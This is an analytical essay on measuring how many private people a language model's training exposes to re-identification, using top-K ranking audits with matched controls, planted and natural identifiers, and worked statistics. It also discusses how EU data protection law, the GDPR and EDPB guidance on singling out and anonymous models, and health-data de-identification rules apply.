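Removing one page about a person from the training data doesn't make them a control. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model whose developers have deleted every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an equally ordinary name, such as "Leo Osborne", because the data would still include reviews and encyclopedia articles about the books.

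Invented people are easier to obtain as controls. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) used control names that software had checked against Wikidata. This check excludes the names of notable people, but a private person may still have one of the remaining names. Invented people also make the control rate too low if the auditor combines names and details at random, because the model can't use patterns that help it guess about real people, such as the Polish surnames common among people born in Poland.

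### Planted records and natural identifiers

A developer can avoid these difficulties by deciding who goes into the training data. It could invent 2,000 people with realistic names and details, choose 1,000 of them at random and plant their records. The other 1,000 are then ideal controls, because chance alone decided which records were planted.

The share of planted records that an audit detects depends heavily on the kind of record. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, planted short secrets in the data used to fine-tune ten small models, then tested how many they could detect while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the secrets they had left out. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they detected 4.2 percent of random secrets, the usual choice, and 49.6 percent of secrets made of new tokens that occurred nowhere else. They conclude that developers who plant random strings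 and find little memorisation are systematically underestimating leaks.

The gain did not hold for Llama 3.2 1B, where random secrets did better than new tokens, at 44.2 against 28.2 percent. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on every token, as in pretraining, instead of only on the secret, its rates fell to 0.8 percent for random secrets and 13.2 percent for new tokens.

A planted record with a unique token is easy to spot, which makes it good for finding the worst case, but no real person's biography contains such a token. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes this trade-off and notes that records closer to the private data may be better for reassuring people that data "like theirs" is safe. A count of identifiable people needs these more realistic records. Planted records also have to be added before training, so they can't be used to test a finished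 model.

*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test models that have already been trained. Web text contains many random strings, such as shortened links, cryptocurrency addresses and file hashes. Anyone who knows the rule behind such a string can generate any number of others. The auditor mixes the real string with, say, 127 newly generated ones and has the model rank them all. If the model never trained on the real string, that string is equally likely to land at any rank.

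For strings from GitHub pages in its training data, Pythia 12B assigned a higher probability to the real string than to a newly generated one 71.8 percent of the time. For GitHub pages outside the training data, the figure was 51.1 percent. For strings from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, it was 50.3 percent even though the model had trained on them. But by combining several such tests over 100 strings, Rossi and colleagues detected every part of the training data they tried, including Stack Exchange, with no false alarms. False alarms appeared when they deliberately generated strings that didn't match the format of the real ones, so choosing control persons by eye could cause them too.

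The ranking test also connects the top-K rate with differential privacy. If training carries a guarantee of strength ε, swapping one record for another can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Rossi and colleagues show that the chance of the real string being among the first K of N is then at most

K × e^ε / (N − 1 + e^ε)

When ε is 0, the limit is K/N, the chance rate. The real string can rank in the top 10 of 1,000 at most 2.7 percent of the time when ε is 1, and at most 7.3 percent when ε is 2. A measured rate well above the limit would show that the guarantee doesn't hold.

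Natural identifiers can show that a particular website was in the training data, and the auditor can then put the people described on that site in the first group. They don't supply control persons, because nobody can generate a new person who was as likely to exist as the real one. The method might work directly for nearly random personal details, such as the last digits of a phone number, if the generated numbers follow the same pattern as the real one. The auditor must still find controls for names, towns and occupations in some other way, and those controls will be imperfect if the training set is secret.

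### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model's training data mention a million private people. An auditor who can search the data draws 1,000 of them at random and finds 1,000 controls of similar age, occupation and region whom the data don't mention. For each person, the auditor gives the model an occupation, a town and one public event. The model, which has no web access, then ranks the 1,000 names in that person's group.

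| K | People in the training data | Controls | Expected by chance | Excess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 62 | 11 | 10 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 205 | 104 | 100 | 10.1% |
| 500 | 590 | 503 | 500 | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |

The controls score close to chance, so these details give away little about a name. At K = 10 the raw rate is 6.2 percent and the excess is 6.2 − 1.1 = 5.1 percent. Another draw of 1,000 people would give a somewhat different result. The standard error of the difference is

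√(0.062 × 0.938 / 1,000 + 0.011 × 0.989 / 1,000) = 0.0083

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95 percent interval of about 3.5 to 6.7 percent. In a population of a million, that is between 35,000 and 67,000 people whom training has made it possible to narrow down to ten candidates out of 1,000.

At K = 1 that formula is unreliable because it assumes a bell-shaped spread, and the controls have only one hit. The Wilson interval, which Francis and Wagner use for precision, works better for small counts. It gives 0.406 to 1.571 percent for the 8 hits and 0.018 to 0.564 percent for the single one. A standard way of combining the two intervals gives the lower end of the excess as

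0.7 − √((0.8 − 0.406)² + (0.564 − 0.1)²) = 0.09 percent

and, by the same method, an upper end of about 1.5 percent. That is anything from 900 to 15,000 people in a million. The audit does suggest that the model has memorised something. If training made no difference, each of the nine hits would be equally likely to fall in either group, and eight or more would fall in the first group only about 2 percent of the time. But it leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. With 10,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.5 to 0.9 percent.

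The estimate of 35,000 to 67,000 people depends on the length of the candidate list. An attacker who can restrict the search to 1,000 people, such as the members of a profession in one region, could use the ranking directly. For an attacker with a register of a million names, a person's place in the top 10 of 1,000 corresponds roughly to a place in the top 10,000. The excess at K = 100 is about twice that at K = 10, but the attacker can shorten the list only tenfold.

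### Precision and the people an average hides

An attacker in this audit who always accepted the model's first name would be right for 8 of the 1,000 people. But suppose that for ten of those people the first name is far more probable than the second, and that all eight correct answers are among those ten. An attacker who guessed only in those cases would be right 80 percent of the time.

Francis and Wagner designed their measure for attacks of this kind. Earlier ones averaged over everybody, so they could miss an attack that works well on a few people. As examples, they cite an attack on Netflix data that was highly confident about 2 of 50 targets and Cohen's identification of three of 135 edX students. Their score combines precision P with recall R, which in their usage is the share of targets for whom the attacker makes a guess, right or wrong:

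score = P × (1 − (log R / log R_min)^α)

If recall is below R_min, the score is R, and α controls how quickly low recall reduces the score. In their illustrations, R_min is 1 in 10,000 and α is 3. The attacker who guesses for everyone has a precision of 0.008 and a recall of 1, which gives a score of 0.008. The attacker who makes ten guesses has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.01, which gives a score of 0.8 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.70.

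In Francis and Wagner's tests on anonymised tables, this approach flagged as risky more than a quarter of the attacks, all of which the older approach had called safe. They acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgment. Ten guesses are also very few, and the Wilson interval for 8 right out of 10 runs from 49 to 94 percent. The auditor should also make the same confident guesses about the controls, because a model equally confident about people it has never seen would mislead the attacker. As in any open-world attack, precision will fall if many of the attacker's real targets have no match.

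### A million of whom?

The worked audit drew its sample from everyone mentioned in the training data, which is harder than it sounds. Software has to decide whether two mentions of Jane Doe concern one woman or two, and some mentions contain too little to describe anyone. Auditors will be tempted to sample people who are easier to test, such as those on a register, or those whose name nobody else on the register shares. Suppose 600,000 of the million are on a register that an attacker could get, and 250,000 of them have a unique name. The same 5.1 percent then describes very different numbers of people:

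| Group that the sample came from | Size | People whom training exposes at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone mentioned | 1,000,000 | 51,000 |
| Everyone on the register | 600,000 | 30,600 |
| Everyone on the register with a unique name | 250,000 | 12,750 |

An auditor who tests only people with unique names and multiplies the result by a million would claim four times as many exposed people as the test supports. Treating everyone outside the sample as safe could instead undercount them, because people with common names may still be identifiable if the attacker also knows their town and occupation.

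Everyone mentioned is the best denominator for estimating how many people a model exposes. People missing from the register count as failures for an attacker who relies on it. Dividing by everyone on the register measures how well the attack works on people it could identify, and matches the usual definition of recall. Francis and Wagner give similar advice for attacks on hand-picked targets, where recall can cover the whole population or only the targets. If an auditor chooses 1,000 people with rare occupations, and such people make up 2 percent of the million (20,000 people), an excess of 5.1 percent means about 1,000 of those 20,000.

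The method of drawing people matters just as much. The easy way is to pick random pages from the training data and test whoever appears on them, but this favors people who appear on many pages. Suppose 900,000 of the million people appear on one page each and have an excess rate of 1 percent, while the other 100,000 appear on 50 pages each and have an excess rate of 20 percent. Drawing people at random gives an average of 2.9 percent, or 29,000 people. Drawing pages at random picks someone from the second group 85 percent of the time and gives an average of 17.1 percent, which would wrongly imply 171,000 people.

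For the same reason, results for well-known people don't apply to everyone else. In Staufer's test with WikiMem, memorisation rates were about twice as high for well-known people as for less-known ones, and even the less-known ones had entries in Wikidata.

Panda and colleagues see a similar bias behind a disagreement between model developers and outside researchers. Developers often report that their models memorise very little, while outsiders keep extracting training data. The developers test with planted strings that models don't easily memorise, and the outsiders look for whatever is easiest to extract, so neither sample represents the people in the data.

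### Errors in both directions

A weak attack makes the count too low. The worked audit found an excess of 51 in 1,000 using one set of details and one wording, and a better prompt might find more people. A model that declines to name private individuals may have learned just as much as one that names them. Auditors of differential privacy therefore treat a successful attack as a lower limit on the leak. Panda and colleagues' audit found an ε of at least about 1 in a model whose training guaranteed an ε of at most 4, so the true value is between the two.

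The supplied list of 1,000 names raises the count, as WikiMem's fixed lists do, because a stranger may have a much longer list or none at all.

An audit with a weak prompt and a supplied list gives neither a lower nor an upper limit on what a stranger could do. An auditor can learn more by running two versions. In the first, the auditor supplies no names and counts a person only if the model produces the name within a fixed number of queries. After subtracting the controls, this count is a fair lower limit for strangers who know the same details. In the second, the auditor uses the best prompts available and a supplied list. This count will usually be higher, but it is an upper limit only for those prompts and that list, since someone may find a better attack.

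### What to publish with the count

The figure of 5.1 percent means little without the conditions that produced it. For the invented audit, a reader would need at least these:

| Item | In the invented audit |
|---|---|
| K, chosen before the test | 10, with 1 as a second figure |
| Length and source of the list | 1,000 names from the person's own group |
| Controls | 1,000 people absent from the training data, matched by age, occupation and region; 11 hits at K = 10 |
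| Sample and denominator | 1,000 people drawn at random from the million private people whom the data mention |
| Prompts | One wording, with occupation, town and one public event |
| Tools | No web search |
| Uncertainty | 3.5–6.7% at K = 10; 0.09–1.5% at K = 1 |

The auditor should also publish both groups' rates for every K, because an auditor who picks K after seeing the results could report an excess of either 0.7 percent or 10.1 percent from the same test. Readers can then choose the K that fits the attacker they have in mind, such as a journalist with time for ten phone calls or an extortionist who would make only one.

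## Whether being one of K candidates is being singled out in law

In the invented audit, training made it possible to narrow down the identities of about 51,000 people in a million to ten candidates each. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only information about identified or identifiable people, so whether it protects these people depends on whether they count as identifiable. If nobody could identify anyone from a model, its developer could treat it as anonymous, and people would have no right to have their details erased from it.

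Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an "identified or identifiable" natural person. Under Recital 26, which is part of the preamble, deciding whether someone is identifiable involves considering all the means that the holder of the data or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Singling out is the only example given. Neither provision defines singling out or contains a number.

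The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national regulators. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it is possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. In one example, several people on a street are wearing black suits and several are walking dogs, but only one is doing both, so the combination identifies that person. An advertising company that recognises a visitor by their browser settings has also identified them.

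A top-K rate that counts names can miss people the law protects. If a model reveals a forum user's illness to anyone who enters their username, that user may be identifiable without appearing on any list of names.

A list of five names, like the description "the person in a black suit", fits several people and identifies none of them. But an attacker can often narrow the list. The Board counts anything from a web search to hiring a specialist as a means of identification, including means that several parties have to combine. Suppose a journalist has ten names, one of them correct, and a phone call establishes whether a person is the right one nine times in ten. After five calls, the journalist has a 45 percent chance of having confirmed the right name. Data is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant in reality, and a 45 percent chance is hard to call insignificant.

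In *OC v Commission*, the EU Court of Justice considered an attacker like this when it judged a press release by what investigative journalists could work out from it, because journalists were the intended readers. A chatbot open to the public probably calls for a similar standard.

The Board also warns regulators and companies against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, which is hard to assess and can change. El Emam and colleagues chose the number of checks by assuming that an extortionist makes one and a journalist 10 or 15, which is hard to reconcile with this warning. The Board does allow comparing the value of the data with the cost of identifying someone, so an auditor could still justify K by the cost of a check.

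Most audits assume the attacker is a stranger, but the Board's list of possible attackers includes partners, colleagues and neighbours. In one of the earlier tests that Branson and colleagues collected, people searched published statistical tables for anyone they could recognise. Their claims about themselves or their family were right 61 percent of the time, and their claims about neighbours 36 percent. All but one of the claims concerned someone they knew.

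### Three tests and a list of five names

European regulators have assessed anonymous data with the same three tests since 2014, when the Article 29 Working Party, the Board's predecessor, set them out in its Opinion 05/2014. A person on a list of five does not get the same result on each:

| Test | What the regulator asks | Result for a person on a list of five |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | Can someone isolate the records that identify one person? | No, unless another detail separates the five |
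| Linkability | Can someone link records about the same person or group of people? | Yes, since the record and the five names concern the same group |
| Inference | Can someone deduce a detail about a person with significant probability? | Sometimes, as when all five men had the same blood test |

The Working Party reached much the same result for k-anonymity, considering that grouping people prevents singling out but leaves some risk of linkage and inference. Failing one of these three tests did not automatically make data personal, but it called for a thorough evaluation of the risk.

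The 2026 draft keeps this structure but renames singling out "No Record Isolation", as McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* explains. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) points out that linkage counts even when it is probabilistic, which would cover most ranked lists. Data that passes all three tests is safely anonymous. If it fails one, the holder has to examine whether someone could single out individuals with techniques precise and reliable enough to treat a person differently. digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB* concludes from this that even a unique record isn't automatically personal data.

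Under the draft, a top-K hit with K above 1 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't settle whether the person is singled out in law. That depends on how easily someone could check the names and how likely the list is to contain the right one.

### A mathematical definition of singling out

Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim formally defined singling out in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2020). An attacker sees what a publisher has released about n people and writes a description. The description isolates someone if exactly one of the n people fits it.

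Isolating someone proves little by itself, because an attacker who has seen nothing can do it by luck. If a share w of the population fits the description, the chance that exactly one of n randomly drawn people fits it is

n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1)

In a group of 365 people, the description "born on 30 April" has about a 37 percent chance of fitting exactly one person. For a description that fits one person in a billion, the chance is about one in 2.7 million. Cohen and Nissim therefore consider only descriptions that fit a negligible share of the population. By their definition, a release prevents singling out if an attacker who has seen it has only a negligible chance of isolating someone with such a description.

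Being one of five gives less protection under this definition than one might expect. Suppose a 5-anonymous hospital file shows five men with the same details, and the combination is so rare that almost nobody else in the population has it. The original file also contained their birthdays, which the hospital removed. The attacker takes the shared details and adds "born between 1 January and 14 March", a period of 73 days, or a fifth of the year. The chance that exactly one of the five fits is

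5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.41

So the attacker isolates one of the men 41 percent of the time. Cohen and Nissim used arguments of this kind to show that k-anonymity does not prevent singling out, contrary to the Working Party's view. They also proved that differential privacy does prevent it.

The attacker in this example still doesn't know which of the five was born in those weeks, so it is hard to see how anyone could treat the man differently, which the Board's draft requires for singling out. The formal definition is stricter than the legal one on this point. Cohen and Nissim present their test as a minimum, so they would say a release that fails it can't satisfy the GDPR's standard either. A regulator applying the draft could disagree.

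The definition is harder to apply to a language model because it assumes a table with one row for each person, drawn at random from a population, and training text has no such rows. The attacker's prompt may also isolate the person before the model responds. For example, "the vet who gave evidence at the planning inquiry" already fits one person, and the model adds only the name. A fair test would compare how often the attacker gets the right name with and without the model.

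An attacker who can't check the names on a list has to pick one. In the invented audit, picking at random from each list of ten would be right for 0.62 percent of the people in the training data and 0.11 percent of the controls. Always picking the first name would be right slightly more often for the people in the training data, at 0.8 percent, and about as often for the controls, at 0.1 percent. The top-1 rate is therefore the relevant figure for this attacker, and a longer list helps only an attacker who has some way to check the names.

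### Whether a model's weights contain personal data

In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it does not, because personal data can remain in a model's parameters in encoded form. Regulators have to decide case by case.

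Some models can never be anonymous, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. Any other model is anonymous only if, for every data subject, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

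The Board expects most models to need a thorough evaluation. Regulators may demand more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. The Board lists several kinds of attack to test against, including membership inference and the regurgitation of training data, and adds that passing a test shows resistance only to that attack. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention ranking people by how well they fit a set of details.

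Five months earlier, the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had taken the opposite view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). Its main argument is that a model processes the name "Mia Müller" as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns in training how often one token follows another in a given context. Unlike these tokens, the authority says, an IP address or a vehicle identification number stands for a particular device or car and so points to its owner. On this view, nothing in the weights relates to Mia Müller, however much effort an attacker makes.

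The authority also doubts that successful extraction would prove otherwise, because a correct detail may be a coincidence, and checking it against the training data takes access and expertise that few people have. Such an attack could also take disproportionate effort, or even be illegal in Germany, and so not be a means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

On this view, people could ask for the correction or erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. The Board accepts something similar, but only if the model is anonymous. Denmark's authority has compared a model to a statistical report, which also contains no personal data.

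The token argument is weak because a database also stores names as numbers that stand for letters, and no single letter is about anybody. It matters whether someone can get the information back out, and models can reproduce some passages of their training data almost word for word. The Board similarly says that information can relate to a person even in a form that hides the connection.

The argument about effort depends on facts that have changed since 2024. In Wen and Li's tests, open-weight models without web search named the person behind 15 to 28 percent of the invented interviews. The attacker needed only a description and could have checked a name with an ordinary search instead of the training data. Everyone in that test had described themselves publicly, though, so Hamburg may still be right about most private people. Even then, the model would not be anonymous under the Board's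 opinion, which requires the likelihood to be insignificant for any data subject.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes a position in between. It argues that a model contains only the few personal details it memorised because they occurred often in the training data. It treats these details as pseudonymised, with the prompt as the key, and argues that whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key depends on the application. This fits the audits fairly well, since a redacted court ruling used as a prompt may be the key to the missing name.

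Germany's federal regulator seems closer to the Board's position than to Hamburg's. When the BfDI (2025) opened a public consultation on AI models, it stated that the models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, and that the results can allow conclusions about specific people.

A shortlist may be personal data even if the model behind it is not. "One of these five people has a conviction for fraud" is information about all five named people, even though four of them have no such conviction. Under the Board's opinion, inaccurate details that a model has inferred statistically are also personal data. An attacker who keeps such a list is therefore probably processing personal data about all five.

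### The SRB judgment and the Commission's proposal

The same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025 in a case about the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced the names with codes and passed the comments to a consultancy. *Pseudonymisation* (Wery, 2025) summarises the ruling as saying that such data can stop being personal for the recipient. The SRB still had to tell the people who commented about the recipient, because the data was personal for the SRB at the time of collection.

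By the same reasoning, a model might be personal data for its developer, who has the training text, and anonymous for a company that uses the model for customer service. But under the Board's draft, data also becomes personal for whoever passes it on if it is reasonably likely to reach someone who may be able to identify people. A developer who publishes a model's weights would therefore have to consider the most capable people likely to download them.

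A single top-K rate per model can't reflect this. The risk depends heavily on whether the attacker has full knowledge or only a voter roll, as the figures for Ohio showed. An auditor would need a separate rate for each kind of recipient, calculated using the register and details that recipient could get.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. According to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026), the Commission said the change would take account of the SRB ruling. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that it could narrow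 the concept of personal data.

Member states removed the new definition from their draft in February 2026. The negotiating position they agreed in October keeps the GDPR's existing wording, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position at that point, so the law could still change.

Under a less noticed recital of the proposal, reproduced in a working document of the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission and the EDPB would set technical criteria to help organisations apply the new definition. This recital bears more directly on top-K rates because the criteria could include a maximum acceptable chance of identification, which the GDPR has never had.

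### Rules that accept a minimum group size

Regulators of clinical trials already use such a number. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada both publish trial reports that companies have anonymised, and both recommend a maximum chance of re-identification of 0.09, roughly the chance of picking the right person from a group of eleven. For the European agency, this threshold applies when a report doesn't pass the Working Party's three tests and the company has to show instead that the risk is low enough.

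Counting people in groups of K or fewer helps apply the 0.09 limit. Anyone who is 10-distinct, meaning in a group of ten or fewer, is over the limit, because a random guess within the group is right at least 10 percent of the time. In the median US state, 92.5 percent of people were 10-distinct to an attacker with full knowledge of a Limited Dataset, and 36 percent were 10-distinct to an attacker with the voter roll. If someone published those records under the 0.09 rule, these shares of people would have too little protection.

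US law on health data sets no minimum number of candidates. Under HIPAA, a hospital can release records without the patients' consent if a qualified expert finds that the risk of identification is "very small". HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* explains that no single numerical level meets this standard in every case, and that HHS sets no universal value for k. It includes a table in which k is 2, but only as an illustration. Experts choose a value to suit the recipient, and some certify a release for a limited time because technology and the available data change.

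The guidance also gives an example of a group count that errs on the side of caution. A dataset contains one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. The expert cannot find out about the other four, so treats the man as unique and recommends deleting his record. A register listing all five would have made him 5-distinct, which might or might not be enough. The cost of a register also matters, and the voter roll was free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin.

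A language model has no groups to count, but an auditor can compare the 0.09 limit, which is a probability, with an attacker's precision. In the invented audit, the first name on the list was right for 0.8 percent of people, far below the limit. Among the ten people for whom the model strongly preferred one name, that name was right 80 percent of the time, nearly nine times the limit. Under the Board's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, so a low average would not be enough.

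### Whether regulators should ask for top-K figures

One argument for asking developers to report a top-K rate is that a model can pass the current tests for regurgitation and membership inference and still put the vet's name second whenever someone describes the planning inquiry. A top-1 rate would miss that too. Regulators have to consider cost, time and labour, and K expresses these in terms people can debate, such as ten phone calls. If every developer used the same K and the same kind of register, regulators could also compare models and see whether a new version exposes more people than the last.

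Regulators are also better placed than anyone else to get a fair count. Outside auditors struggle to find control persons because the training data are secret, but data protection authorities can order a company to give them access to personal data and other information they need for an investigation.

The main objection is that a top-K rate can't establish whether a model is anonymous, because the rate is an average and the standard covers any data subject. If an auditor tests 1,000 people drawn at random from a million and finds no hits, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 people, at 95 percent confidence. A developer could present that zero as proof of anonymity. To show that a model is not anonymous, a regulator may need only one clear case of a private person whose memorised details come out in response to an ordinary question.

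The count also covers only inference from details to a name. If a model gives Jane Doe's diagnosis to anyone who types her name, it reveals personal data about her even if nobody could identify her from the diagnosis. Her case fits the definition of personal data that Staufer uses for WikiMem, but she would count as safe under a top-K rate for people.

To run the test, a developer or regulator would also have to compile the names, towns, jobs and life events of thousands of private people, the sort of file that data protection law discourages. Planting records of invented people in the training data would avoid this, but only for models that developers haven't trained yet.

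On balance, regulators have good reason to ask for top-K figures, but not as evidence that a model is anonymous. The figures would be more useful once a regulator has accepted that the model contains personal data. A developer who relies on "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for using that data must weigh those interests against the rights of the people concerned, and the Board's opinion allows safeguards to count in that assessment. It matters to the assessment whether a stranger could narrow the identities of 500 people or 50,000 to K candidates each, and whether a safeguard halves that number.
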